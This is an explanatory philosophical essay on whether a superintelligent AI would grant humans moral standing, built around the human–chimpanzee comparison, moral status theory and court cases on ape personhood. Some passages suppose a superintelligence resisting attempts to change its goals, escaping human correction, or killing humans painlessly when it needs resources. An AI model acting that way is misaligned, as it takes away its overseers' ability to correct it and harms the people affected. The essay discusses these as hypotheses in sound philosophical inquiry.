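# Would a superintelligent AI grant humans moral standing? The chimpanzee comparison and the grounds of moral status

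## What it means to have moral standing, and what the question asks

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system whose intellect would far exceed that of any human. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a system would treat humans as beings that matter for their own sake, and both sides often compare humans with chimpanzees. Humans rank chimpanzees below themselves and use them for human purposes, and people commonly defend this ranking by saying that humans are more intelligent. A superintelligence could defend whatever it did to humans in the same way.

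In steps, the reasoning runs:

1. Humans are far more intelligent than chimpanzees.
2. A being that is far more intelligent than another may use the other for its own ends.
3. So humans may use chimpanzees for human ends.

If a superintelligence takes the place of the humans, and humans take the place of the chimpanzees, step 2 implies that the superintelligence may use humans for its own ends. Anyone who relies on step 2 against chimpanzees has to accept it against humans too, or explain why it stops holding just above the human level.

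Few philosophers state the premise this bluntly, but many hold something close to it. Figdor, in *The Psychological Speciesism of Humanism*, describes "humanists" who assign the highest moral status to all humans, directly or indirectly because of humans' uniquely superior cognitive abilities. Ball and Sachs (2019), in *Scepticism about moral superiority*, criticize the inference itself. They find moral superiority a dubious notion, and they think the obvious repairs to the argument commit the "naturalistic fallacy", roughly the mistake of inferring what ought to be from what is. But humans who drop the premise need some other reason for ranking themselves above chimpanzees, and that reason may serve them no better against a superintelligence.

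Writers on AI more often use the comparison to make a point about power. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online forum post, gives the usual version, in which humans are somewhat like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and humans control the future of life on earth, including that of chimpanzees. Another post, *Are We Their Chimps?*, argues that a superintelligence would preserve humans because it would see them as its precursors and identify with them, as humans to some extent identify with chimpanzees. One commenter replied that chimpanzees do not have many rights, and another that highly intelligent people care as little about those rights as most people do. These are predictions about behaviour. Discussing whether the superintelligence would be justified in what it did requires some vocabulary from moral philosophy.

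### The basic terms

A being has *moral standing* if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others have reason to count its interests. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an animal whose suffering people have some moral reason to avoid for the animal's sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. A fingernail has no moral standing, so cutting one needs no moral justification.

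Many philosophers use "moral standing" and "moral status" interchangeably, but it is useful to reserve *moral status* for the kind or degree of standing a being has, which determines what others may do to it. Although a dog and its owner both have standing, a vet may put down an unwanted dog but not an unwanted person.

The philosopher David DeGrazia gives a more exact test in *Robots with Moral Status?* (2022). For a being to have moral status, it must have interests, moral agents must have obligations about how they treat it, and those obligations must be based on its interests. A cat passes because it has an interest in not being hurt, and that interest is why people ought not to torment it. A car needs oil but has no interests, because nothing that happens to it is good or bad from its own point of view. The last condition excludes protection that exists only for somebody else's benefit.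 Kant thought that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead them to mistreat humans, and a rule made for that reason protects the animal without giving it moral standing.

A *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) uses the philosopher Shelly Kagan's description of a moral patient as a being that matters "in its own right, for its own sake". A *moral agent* is a being that can understand moral reasons and be held to them, such as an ordinary adult. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent, and so is a wolf, which does nothing wrong when it kills a lamb.

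Whether humans' moral standing would give a superintelligence reasons to treat them well depends on whether it is a moral agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the reasons that come with a being's moral status are impartial, meaning that they apply to every moral agent, including an "intelligent Martian", regardless of any special relationship. A superintelligence that was a moral agent would therefore have these reasons even though it belonged to no human family or nation. If it were not a moral agent, humans would still have moral standing, but the system would have no obligation to respect it and could destroy them without wronging them, as an asteroid could.

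*Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as the pain of a toothache. DeGrazia counts emotions too, so a robot with no sense of touch would be sentient if it minded getting a child to school late. *Consciousness* is broader and covers any subjective experience. A being that saw colours but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious without being sentient.

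The principle of *equal consideration of interests*, popularized by the philosopher Peter Singer, requires that similar interests count equally, whoever has them. If a pig and a person are in equally bad pain, their pain matters equally. The principle does not require equal treatment. Its defenders usually add that an adult human loses far more by dying than a bird does, so the human has a stronger interest in staying alive.

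### What the word "superintelligence" leaves open

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines it as any intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) gives a similar definition. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it could only play chess. The scientific community achieves more than any individual scientist, but it does not qualify either because it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect.

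This definition is based on performance. It does not require experience, and Bostrom writes of the inner conscious life of an artificial intellect "if it has one". It also does not require any particular goal. A superintelligence might have serving humanity as its highest goal, with no wish to be free of the task, or it might have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change that goal.

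The mention of wisdom and social skills does not imply good will. Someone can be very good at judging what would be wise for a person to do, or at reading what that person feels, without caring how the person fares. Confidence tricksters, for example, are good at reading people's feelings. So we cannot infer from the word "superintelligence" alone that such an AI would suffer, or that it would care whether anyone else did.

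### Having standing, recognising it and acting on it

People who ask whether a superintelligence would grant humans moral standing may be asking any of three questions: whether humans would have moral standing, whether the superintelligence would recognise it, and whether the superintelligence would act on it. A yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the next, as the history of slavery shows.

Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, hold that all ordinary adult humans have equal moral status, and that societies which do not treat them as equals ought to. Enslaved people therefore had equal status even though those who held power over them failed to recognise it. Most ordinary members of slave-owning societies would have rejected this claim. Aristotle argued that some humans lacked the capacities for significant deliberation and foresight and were therefore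 "natural slaves" who needed masters. His argument is uncomfortably similar to the chimpanzee argument, since both use a supposed difference in intellect to justify a right to rule. Even people who recognised that others had equal rights did not always act accordingly. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1809 that Black people's degree of talent, whatever it was, was no measure of their rights, but he held people in slavery until his death in 1826.

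A superintelligence could fail to recognize humans' moral standing or fail to act on it. It might overlook that standing or argue against it, as Aristotle did with the standing of slaves. Or it might conclude that humans matter but continue with an unrelated task, such as making paperclips, because its goals give it no reason to act on that conclusion. How closely intelligence and goals are linked is a question about action, and answering it would not settle whether humans have standing.

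A superintelligence could also treat humans well without recognizing their moral standing. A system built to serve humanity might look after people admirably and hold no view on whether they matter, but they would be safe only as long as it kept that goal. For human survival, the system's actions matter most. But whether humans would have a just complaint against it depends on whether they have standing, and the system's opinion on that may be irrelevant.

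### Two senses of "grant"

Whether the machine's opinion is relevant depends partly on what "grant" means. Granting moral standing could mean conferring it, as a government does when it makes an applicant a citizen. It could also mean acknowledging it, as when a debater grants a point whose soundness doesn't depend on her agreement.

Moral realists can accept "grant" only in the sense of "acknowledge". *Kantian Constitutivism as an Alternative to Moral Realism* (Turan, 2022) describes realism as the view that some moral statements are true whatever attitudes people take towards them, and that humans discover moral facts rather than create them. If a realist is right that humans have standing, a superintelligence that denied it would be making a mistake, just as it would if it got a sum wrong. Bostrom observes that, to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit, a superintelligence could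 easily surpass humans in moral thinking. This might reassure realists somewhat, but a better moral thinker might also discover that humans have overrated themselves.

Anti-realists deny that there are independent moral facts of this kind, and many of them think standing depends in some way on attitudes or practices. On such views, granting standing can mean conferring it. Torrance's *Artificial consciousness and artificial ethics* describes a version of this dispute about the standing of machines. On his realist view, a being's moral status is an objective property, closely tied to its ability to experience satisfaction or suffering. A "social-relationist" denies that there is any such objective property. The same dispute arises when a machine judges whether humans have standing.

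Anti-realists who think moral standing depends on attitudes still have to say whose attitudes count. A superintelligence would not necessarily abolish human standing by withholding it, because humans could go on valuing one another and condemn the machine's conduct by their own standards. But these anti-realists could not claim that the machine had overlooked a fact.

There are also positions in between. Kantian constitutivists try to derive moral requirements from what it is to be a rational agent. If they succeed, those requirements would already bind a superintelligence that acts for reasons. Arruda (2019), in *Why Moral Status Matters for Metaethics*, uses moral status to test metaethical theories. She argues that a satisfactory theory must explain what moral status is without presupposing its own truth, and in a way that fits with the lasting disagreement about what moral status consists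 in. She concludes that a realism which counts moral facts among natural facts passes this test, while quasi-realism, which starts from attitudes and tries to justify talk of moral truth, fails. If she is right, that favours the acknowledging sense. But the dispute over realism is much older than the question about AI and remains unsettled, and anyone who thinks about human standing has to take that into account.

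### Some standing and equal standing

Even if a superintelligence acknowledged that humans matter for their own sake, that alone might give them little protection. Philosophers reserve the term *full moral status* for the status they usually ascribe to human persons, and all who have it have it equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its main component is a very stringent presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or directly making it suffer, even for the sake of others. Under most circumstances, for example, nobody may kill one person with full status to save several. Some philosophers add strong reasons to aid such beings and to treat them fairly.

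A being below that level can have moral standing and still have little protection. There might be a presumption against causing a chicken pain but none against killing it. Or a being's good might count only as part of the overall good, so that others could rightly sacrifice it whenever that produced more good overall. A superintelligence that placed humans at such a level could take care never to hurt them and still kill them painlessly when it needed the land.

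Chimpanzees are in roughly this position now. *Artificial Persons* (2026) makes the point about arguments from sentience in general: *Artificial Persons* (2026) describes their practical upshot as a call to weigh the interests of animals or AI systems alongside human interests, without treating those beings as fundamentally equal to humans. Law and public opinion show the same gap. As *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) notes, the public, professionals and policymakers generally favour reducing the suffering of animals that may be sentient, but the protections they support are much weaker than those humans enjoy. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

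A being can have less moral standing than another and still matter a great deal. DeGrazia assumes that every being with moral status has a substantial amount of it, enough that people may not override a canary's interest in flying just to have a pretty bird in a cage. He also finds promising the view that only persons have rights, a further protection that keeps a being's most important interests from being sacrificed for the general benefit. Humans would presumably want a superintelligence to grant them rights, but on that view they would have to show more than that they can suffer.

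It is also uncertain whether a being could have higher moral status than humans. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes that most philosophers place humans at the top and that the phrase "full moral status" presupposes this. In *Superhuman Moral Standing* he asks whether some future being might rank higher. The answer depends partly on whether status stops rising once a being is a person or keeps rising with the capacities that ground it.

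Humans making a claim on a superintelligence could appeal to their intelligence, their personhood, or their capacity to feel. They could also appeal to kinship, since humans made it, or to consistency, by asking it to treat them as it would want something stronger to treat it.

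## How humans treat chimpanzees, and what the comparison can show

Chimpanzees cannot appeal to humans on any of these grounds, but other humans have done so for them before research agencies, legislatures and courts. These advocates have won chimpanzees some protection but have lost nearly every case about rights. This record is evidence about how a superintelligence might treat humans only to the extent that the two situations are alike.

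### What chimpanzees can do

In 1960 Jane Goodall watched wild chimpanzees at Gombe, in present-day Tanzania, push stems into a termite mound and eat the insects that clung to them. Some first stripped the leaves from a twig to make a tool, and many scientists had thought only humans made tools. Chimpanzees in parts of West Africa crack nuts with stones. In 1999 Andrew Whiten and colleagues compared seven long-term field studies and found 39 behaviours, including ways of using tools and grooming, that were common in some communities and missing from others for no obvious ecological reason.

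Chimpanzees also keep track of what others can see. In 2000 Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello had low-ranking chimpanzees compete with high-ranking ones for two pieces of food, one in the open and one behind a barrier where only the low-ranking animal could see it. The low-ranking animals went for the hidden piece more often. It is less clear whether chimpanzees understand beliefs. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tracked the eyes of apes watching a film in which a man searched for something that had moved while he was away. The apes tended to look first at the place where he would wrongly expect to find it. Sceptics reply that the apes could have predicted this without any idea of belief, by learning that people search where they last saw a thing.

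The most famous memory experiment involved Ayumu, a young chimpanzee in Kyoto who had learned the numerals 1 to 9. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported in 2007 that they had flashed five numerals on a touchscreen for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds and then covered them with white squares. The participant had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. Ayumu got about 80% of trials right at every duration. University students did about as well at 650 milliseconds but fell to around 40% at 210.

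But Ayumu had practised far more than the students had. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) found that people given long practice at a similar task could match him, and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) found that they could beat him. The experiments support the claim that a well-trained chimpanzee can do as well as well-trained people on a hard memory task. They don't support Vinding's broader claim, in *Consciousness* and a companion essay on chimpanzees and AI, that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans.

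### From the laboratory to the sanctuary

Conservation groups usually estimate that about 170,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees remain in the wild, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature lists the species as endangered. Hunters kill them for meat. Farmers, loggers and miners clear their forests, and diseases such as Ebola kill many more. Few of the people who clear the forests have anything against chimpanzees or want anything from them.

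Humans have deliberately used captive chimpanzees in spaceflight and medical research. The US Air Force trained them for the space programme, and one called Ham flew into space in January 1961, before any human had. Medical researchers later infected chimpanzees with hepatitis viruses and HIV, because few other animals can catch these viruses. In 2011, US laboratories and reserve facilities still had 937 chimpanzees available for research, according to *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (2011), an Institute of Medicine and National Research Council study for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research.

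NIH had asked the study committee only whether the research was scientifically necessary. The committee insisted that ethics was part of that question, because chimpanzees' genetic closeness to humans makes them unusually useful for research but also means that using them requires a stronger justification. It concluded that most current biomedical use was unnecessary. But it would have allowed a study only if no other suitable model existed, researchers could not ethically do the study on humans, and forgoing it would significantly slow or prevent important advances against life-threatening or debilitating conditions. The committee split evenly on whether developing a hepatitis C vaccine required chimpanzees.

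The condition about human subjects assumes that humans and chimpanzees differ in moral status. If an experiment is too harmful to perform on a person, that counts towards permission to perform it on a chimpanzee.

NIH accepted the committee's criteria when the report came out in December 2011. In June 2013 it decided to cut its chimpanzee research sharply and keep only 50 animals in reserve, and in November 2015 it gave up the reserve. Its director, Francis Collins, gave two reasons in the announcement (NIH, 2015). Demand from researchers had fallen sharply, and that June the US Fish and Wildlife Service had listed captive chimpanzees as endangered, so anyone planning a harmful experiment now needed a permit. Wild chimpanzees had been listed as endangered since 1990, but until 2015 captive ones were listed only as "threatened", under a special rule that let laboratories keep using them. Collins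 added that NIH would continue to support research on other primates.

NIH has been slow to retire its research chimpanzees. Mcconnaughey (2016), in *NIH*, reported a plan to move the last federal chimpanzees to Chimp Haven, a sanctuary in Louisiana, by autumn 2026. NIH later decided that 44 animals at Alamogordo in New Mexico were too frail to travel and would stay there for life. It reversed that decision in November 2024 because, according to KIOS's *Aging former research chimps move to Chimp Haven* (2025), the animals' longtime carers were about to retire and would be hard to replace. Twenty-one chimpanzees made the move, and one, Patricia, died on the way. According to VICE's *America's Last NIH Research Chimps Are Retiring*, a final group of 33 was still waiting in Texas more than a decade after NIH had promised to retire them. FOX 7 Austin's *NIH-owned chimpanzees at Texas facility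 to be relocated to Louisiana federal sanctuary* (2026) reports that their transfer will start in early 2027.

### Chimpanzees in court

Other campaigners wanted apes to have rights that did not depend on researchers' needs. In 1993 the philosophers Paola Cavalieri and Peter Singer launched the Great Ape Project, which demanded that all great apes have a right to life, protection of their individual liberty and protection from torture. A committee of the Spanish parliament endorsed the project in 2008, but no law followed at the time.

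The Nonhuman Rights Project has brought habeas corpus cases in the United States since 2013, first for chimpanzees in New York and later for elephants too. Habeas corpus is the procedure by which a court makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. No American court has freed an animal this way. The Colorado Supreme Court held in January 2025 that the remedy is available only to humans, "no matter how cognitively, psychologically, or socially sophisticated" an animal may be (Merrill, *Elephants denied ‘personhood’ must sue to leave Colorado zoo*). In Argentina, however, a judge granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee called Cecilia in 2016 and sent her from a zoo in Mendoza to a sanctuary in Brazil.

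The latest chimpanzee case concerns seven animals at the DeYoung Family Zoo in Michigan. Ackerman (2025) wrote for a unanimous Court of Appeals panel in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*. The panel reasoned that the common law treats humans as persons and animals as property, with no exception for "intelligent" animals. Such an exception would have no natural stopping point, it said, since even a dog can tell being kicked from being stumbled over. The panel also held that animals do not belong to the political community, drawing on Thomas Hobbes's view that people cannot make covenants with beasts because beasts do not understand human speech, and on an earlier New York ruling that animals cannot bear legal duties.

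In July 2026, the Michigan Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026). Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented, pointing out that if personhood required the ability to take on duties, humans who cannot make decisions for themselves because of age or infirmity would not be persons either. One possible answer, used in the New York ruling, is to assess the capacity for duties across the whole species. Welch also called the evidence of chimpanzees' self-awareness, planning and grief "seemingly undisputed", but the trial court had dismissed the case without a hearing, so nobody had tested the evidence there.

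The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026) asked the Michigan court to reconsider its ruling, partly because a Hawaii appeal court had already relied on that ruling in deciding against two elephants, Mari and Vaigai. In Pennsylvania, a judge issued a habeas corpus order for five elephants, as WPXI's *Court orders advance animal rights group’s lawsuit against Pittsburgh Zoo* reports. Such an order only begins the court's inquiry, and the zoo had asked the judge to dismiss the case.

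The Hawaii Supreme Court heard the elephants' appeal in November 2026. According to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*, Justice Sabrina McKenna worried about a "slippery slope" in which requests for other species would overwhelm the courts. Justice Todd Eddins brought up the Great Gazoo, an intelligent alien from the cartoon *The Flintstones*. Antena 3's *Elefanții Mari si Vaigai au ajuns la Curtea Supremă* (2026) reports that he asked whether such a being could seek habeas corpus if humans held it captive. However intelligent it was, it could not do so if only humans can be natural persons in law.

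Legal personhood and moral status are different things. A corporation is a legal person, though nobody thinks it can suffer, and a judge who believes that chimpanzees matter a great deal may still leave it to legislators to recognize that in law. But the Michigan panel's test is relevant here because it depends on who belongs to the community and can take on its duties, rather than on intelligence. A superintelligence that used this test could exclude humans without claiming to be more intelligent than they are.

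Chimpanzees gained protection late, and it is only partial. Humans have tended to set it aside when keeping it would require a large sacrifice. Laboratories kept their exemption while they wanted the animals, and NIH gave up its reserve of chimpanzees when hardly anyone was asking to use them. The European Union bans research on great apes, but its directive lets member states make exceptions for an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening or debilitating human disease.

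Self-interest does not explain everything, however. Demand for research chimpanzees in the United States fell partly because NIH had adopted strict criteria after years of public pressure. NIH also ended the research even though half of the study committee thought a hepatitis C vaccine might require chimpanzees, and it has paid for the animals' retirement. Humans have therefore made some sacrifices for chimpanzees, though so far modest ones.

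### Control, treatment and status

People use the comparison with apes to make claims about control, treatment and status. The best-known claim about control comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). Millions of years ago the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas' survival now depends on humans. Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Gorillas would have this problem even if every human were kind to them, because humans would still control their future.

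Dominance alone is not enough to predict how the stronger party will treat the weaker one. Humans decide where the retired chimpanzees at Chimp Haven live and with whom, and those chimpanzees live well. The laboratory record shows how humans behaved, but they acted from human motives. They wanted medicines and land, and they felt some sympathy for animals with faces and families rather like their own. A superintelligence might share none of these motives, and it could then treat humans much better or much worse than humans have treated chimpanzees.

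Neither humans' power over chimpanzees nor their treatment of them settles what moral status chimpanzees have. Leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees, and nobody infers that leopards matter more. If humans have treated chimpanzees wrongly, their conduct shows what powerful beings might do, but it doesn't support the idea that they are entitled to do it. The fact that humans dominate chimpanzees therefore doesn't show that a superintelligence would have higher moral status than humans. Conversely, proving that chimpanzees have full moral status would not by itself free any of them from captivity.

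### Where the comparison breaks down

The prediction that a superintelligent AI would control humans as humans control chimpanzees rests on a single case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks for other cases and does not find the pattern repeated. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but they do not dominate them or reshape the forest to suit themselves. The paper suggests that humans may have come to dominate because of some qualitative difference, and leaves open whether a similar difference would separate AI from humans. One reader added that most encounters in nature are unlike chess. In a game of chicken, for example, a player who visibly commits to driving straight can beat a cleverer opponent, who then has to swerve. This makes human defeat less certain, though it would be little help against an opponent that could make such commitments too.

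Human culture may explain human dominance better than the individual brain does. Vinding describes two steps from nothing to something: humans acquired symbolic language, and they began to build on the inventions of earlier generations. He argues that both steps happened largely through culture, long after the human and chimpanzee lineages split, and that neither can happen again. An AI could improve on human science but could not repeat the step from no science to some.

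An experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gives this some support. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. The chimpanzees did about as well as the children on problems of space, quantity and cause. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got roughly three quarters right and the chimpanzees about a third. But the brain matters too, since a chimpanzee raised among people does not learn physics. One commenter on the forum post goes too far in claiming that humans and chimpanzees have virtually the same individual intelligence.

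If culture was decisive, that is partly reassuring. Much of human power lies in institutions and accumulated tools, so a single clever machine would not automatically gain the kind of power over humans that humans have over chimpanzees. But an AI learns from human text, so it starts with much of what people took thousands of years to write down. Other readers of the forum post noted that it could also copy itself in minutes and have expert knowledge of every field at once. Its dependence on text does suggest a limit. One of these readers remarked that the same program would have learned much less in 1950, before there was an internet to train it on. A system that could run its own experiments would depend less on human writing.

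Biologists needed decades of fieldwork to learn what chimpanzees want and fear. An AI trained on human writing would start with many first-hand descriptions of what hurts people and why they object to it, so it would have little excuse for overlooking human interests. But it could know about those interests without caring about them, and human writing also contains the arguments people have devised for using weaker beings.

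Humans build the AI, so they have a chance to shape it that chimpanzees never had with humans. They can choose what a system learns to pursue, test it, and decline to build or release it. This advantage affects whether humans control the AI and, if the designers succeed, how it treats them. It lasts only while humans can still correct the AI, and they may give it the wrong goals by mistake. It does not settle whether an AI would owe humans anything for creating it or feel any kinship with them.

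Humans can also state their own case. Welch retells a story about Bruno, a chimpanzee at a biomedical facility whom researchers had taught some American Sign Language. When a visiting psychologist, Mark Bodamer, asked him his name, Bruno signed "KEY OUT". Bodamer signed that he could not help, and Bruno walked to the back of his cage. Psychologists have long disputed how much apes mean by their signs. Herbert Terrace concluded in 1979 that Nim, a chimpanzee he had tried to teach to sign, mostly imitated his teachers and never formed real sentences. But Bruno could ask to be let out without using grammar, and Bodamer understood the request even though he had no power to grant it.

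Language would help humans most if the superintelligence were open to reasons. It would also remove Hobbes's objection, since humans and a superintelligence could understand each other well enough to make agreements. But both sides would have to be willing, and humans would have to offer something the superintelligence wanted.

### Have humans crossed a threshold that chimpanzees never reached?

Some critics of the comparison think that the important mental divide is between humans and less capable animals, and that no similar divide separates humans from more capable minds. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish cannot think abstractly at all. Humans can think abstractly, so they can grasp the general nature of many minds more capable than their own. The writer Ramez Naam gives the extreme example of a computer built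 around a star. People can already calculate how much computing it could do and how long its signals would take to reach the next star.

No chimpanzee could describe the limits of a human laboratory, whereas humans write at length about the limits of possible machines. But chimpanzees can evidently learn from others what they fail to invent. In a 2024 study, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave groups of chimpanzees a puzzle that none of them solved in three months. After the researchers trained one animal in each group, 14 others picked up the skill. Nobody has seen chimpanzees build on such skills over generations as humans do.

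General understanding may also help humans less than Hanson and Naam suppose. A chess player can know how a program works and have no idea why it made a particular move. Vinding uses chess to argue that human ability covers a wide range. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, a beginner scores about 300, the best human has reached 2,882, and perfect play might score around 3,600. The best human is therefore much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But by Vinding's figure, a player 700 points behind would win only about 1.5% of the time. So an AI could beat humans at nearly everything that mattered without being as far above them as they are above chimpanzees.

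Humans also cannot rule out a further threshold just because they cannot imagine one. Chimpanzees presumably have no notion of the mathematics they lack. Humans can at least ask whether they lack something similar, but being able to ask does not show that they don't. Readers of the forum post suggested some candidates that are not higher levels of reasoning, such as a mind's ability to make loyal copies of itself and merge their memories.

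Even if most humans are past a threshold of abstract reasoning, some are not. Newborn babies and people with advanced dementia cannot follow Naam's calculation. A superintelligence that gave standing only to beings that can reason abstractly would therefore leave out some of the people Welch had in mind when she objected to the test of duties.

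## Whether intelligence gives a being moral standing

Behind the claim that humans may use chimpanzees because humans are cleverer, there is usually a claim about moral status. Extended upwards to a superintelligence, the argument runs:

1. Chimpanzees have lower moral status than humans because they are less intelligent.
2. If a gap in intelligence justifies ranking one being below another, a gap at least as large justifies the same ranking anywhere on the scale.
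3. A superintelligence would exceed humans in intelligence by at least as much as humans exceed chimpanzees.
4. So humans would have lower moral status than a superintelligence.

Step 3 may not hold for the first superintelligence, but that would protect humans only until someone built a better one. Anyone who grants step 3 must accept the conclusion or reject step 1 or step 2. The conclusion is less drastic than it sounds, because a being with lower moral status may still have enough for killing it to be wrong. Rejecting step 1 means denying that intelligence is what puts chimpanzees below humans. Those who reject step 2 have to explain why the ranking stops at humans, and they usually argue that all beings above a certain level count equally.

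Step 1 contains two claims, that chimpanzees have lower moral standing than humans and that this is because they are less intelligent. A few philosophers, whom Figdor calls a "tiny egalitarian minority", deny the first claim. Philosophers more often object to the second.

### Solving problems with nothing at stake

A superintelligence is exceptionally good at solving problems, but that skill alone does not give it interests, which DeGrazia's test requires for moral status. A navigation program finds the quickest route across a city better than most taxi drivers do. If somebody deletes it halfway through a journey, the driver is worse off but the program isn't, because it never benefited from finding routes. That would be true even if it were a thousand times better at finding them.

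Pursuing a goal does not seem to be enough to give a system interests. A guided missile steers towards a target and sometimes misses, but nobody thinks that missing is bad for the missile. Some philosophers believe that a richer kind of goal-seeking, with something like real desires, would give a system interests even if it had no experiences. If they are right, those interests come from the system's desires, and a much less intelligent system with equally strong desires would have the same interests at stake.

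In the more familiar reverse case, a mouse with a broken leg can solve very few problems but has plenty at stake. Intelligence is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for moral standing. Someone who ranks humans above chimpanzees can accept this and claim only that, among beings that already matter, the more intelligent ones matter more.

### Is the inference a fallacy?

Ball and Sachs doubt that this claim makes sense. They were responding to an article in which the primatologists Colin Chapman and Michael Huffman said that people had justified cruelty to animals by arguing that humans are intellectually superior, therefore morally superior, and therefore free to kill animals and destroy their habitats. Chapman and Huffman disputed the first step, because many traits once thought uniquely human differ from those of other species only in degree. Several commentators replied that humans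 are obviously cleverer. Ball and Sachs were inclined to agree, and looked for the mistake in the later steps of the argument.

Ball and Sachs point out that one thing can be superior to another only in some quality that comes in degrees, as one car accelerates faster or costs less than another. Moral superiority would need such a quality, and it would also have to determine how others must treat the being that has it. The old idea of a Great Chain of Being arguably supplied one, namely how much God loves each creature. Without the theology, Ball and Sachs find it unclear what the quality could be. If "morally superior" were simply defined as "permitted to kill the other and destroy its habitat", the claim of superiority would add nothing to the argument, which would go straight from a fact about intellect to a permission. They call this the naturalistic fallacy.

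The charge is fair against the argument as stated, but a defender can easily remove the jump by adding a moral premise, such as that much more intelligent beings have higher status. Steps 1 and 2 above already contain a premise of this sort. An argument based on pain also needs a moral premise to get from "chimpanzees feel pain" to "it is wrong to hurt them". So the charge does not show that intelligence is a worse ground for moral standing than any other, but it does mean that people who rely on intelligence must state and defend their moral premise.

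The doubt about moral superiority would be a more serious objection if it were correct. If there were no moral quality that comes in degrees, humans could not rank below a superintelligence or above chimpanzees. Ball and Sachs do not try to prove that no such quality exists, and some philosophers, including Kagan, have developed detailed theories of ranked status.

The premise that greater intelligence gives a being higher moral status is hard to defend. Figdor observes that eagles see much better than people and dogs have a much better sense of smell, yet no account of moral status makes their lives more valuable for that reason. People admire geniuses but don't grant them higher moral status. Figdor also thinks the appeal to human cognition is circular. Species have evolved different capacities, and in her view those differences cannot by themselves make one life worth more than another.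 Anyone who says that human cognition does so has therefore already assumed that human lives are more valuable.

A measure of intelligence that favours humans looks arbitrary. A defender might avoid circular reasoning by using a measure that does not mention humans, such as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, but a superintelligence would beat humans on that kind of measure.

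A better defence is that intelligence, unlike sharp eyesight, is necessary for other morally important capacities. Steinbock (1978), in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, gives three examples. Humans can be responsible for what they do. They can help someone simply because they recognise that person's need as a reason to help. They also want to direct their own lives, so being enslaved, even by a kind master, is an affront to them in a way that being owned is not to a horse. Rats that invade a house and bite the children can't be persuaded that this is unjust, and Steinbock thinks it reasonable to give rats a separate and lower status. She allows that chimpanzees who have learned a language might be capable of helping for moral reasons.

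If Steinbock is right, intelligence matters as a means to these capacities. Humans already have them, and a superintelligence could reason with humans in a way that humans cannot reason with rats. She therefore treats a minimal level of intelligence as a cut-off and does not think moral status must keep rising above it.

### Newton and the newborn baby

In a letter of February 1809, published as *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire*, Jefferson wrote that talent is no measure of rights. Isaac Newton's superior understanding, he said, had not made Newton "Lord of the person or property of others". Jefferson had earlier expressed doubts about Black people's intelligence, and Grégoire, a French bishop, had sent him a book on Black literature. In October 1809, in a letter published as *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow*, Jefferson called Grégoire credulous and belittled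 the mind of the Black almanac-maker Benjamin Banneker.

The earlier letter may have been partly politeness. But its principle does not depend on whether Grégoire was right about talent, and Jefferson evidently thought he was wrong. Singer, in *All Animals Are Equal*, quotes the passage about Newton and extends it to other species. If greater intelligence does not entitle one human to use another, he asks, how can it entitle humans to exploit animals? He argues that human equality never rested on equal ability, so even if researchers found real differences in ability between the races or sexes, nobody's interests would deserve less consideration.

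By the same principle, a superintelligence would not own people merely because it understood more than they did. Newton understood far more than some other humans did, and far more than he himself had as a newborn. This counts against the objection that he was only a little cleverer than his neighbours and that a really large gap would be different.

Philosophers call the reasoning that starts from such people the *argument from marginal cases*, a name that some of them dislike. Jeremy Bentham gave an early version in 1789, as *Study Guide Peter Singer's Animal Liberation* notes, when he observed that a grown horse or dog is far more rational than a month-old baby. In steps:

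1. Some humans, such as newborn babies and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities, are no more intelligent than some animals.
2. If intelligence fixed moral status, these humans would have no higher status than those animals.
3. They do have higher status.
4. So intelligence does not fix moral status.

Singer uses the first two steps to test people's consistency. He asks whether a researcher who experiments on an animal would be willing to do the same to an orphaned human infant who is no more aware of what is happening. (The infant is an orphan so that parents' feelings do not come into it.) A researcher who refuses is favouring the infant because of its species. Singer concludes that the animal's interests deserve the same weight as the infant's. But the test shows only that the researcher's views conflict, and someone could resolve the conflict by giving the infant's interests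 less weight.

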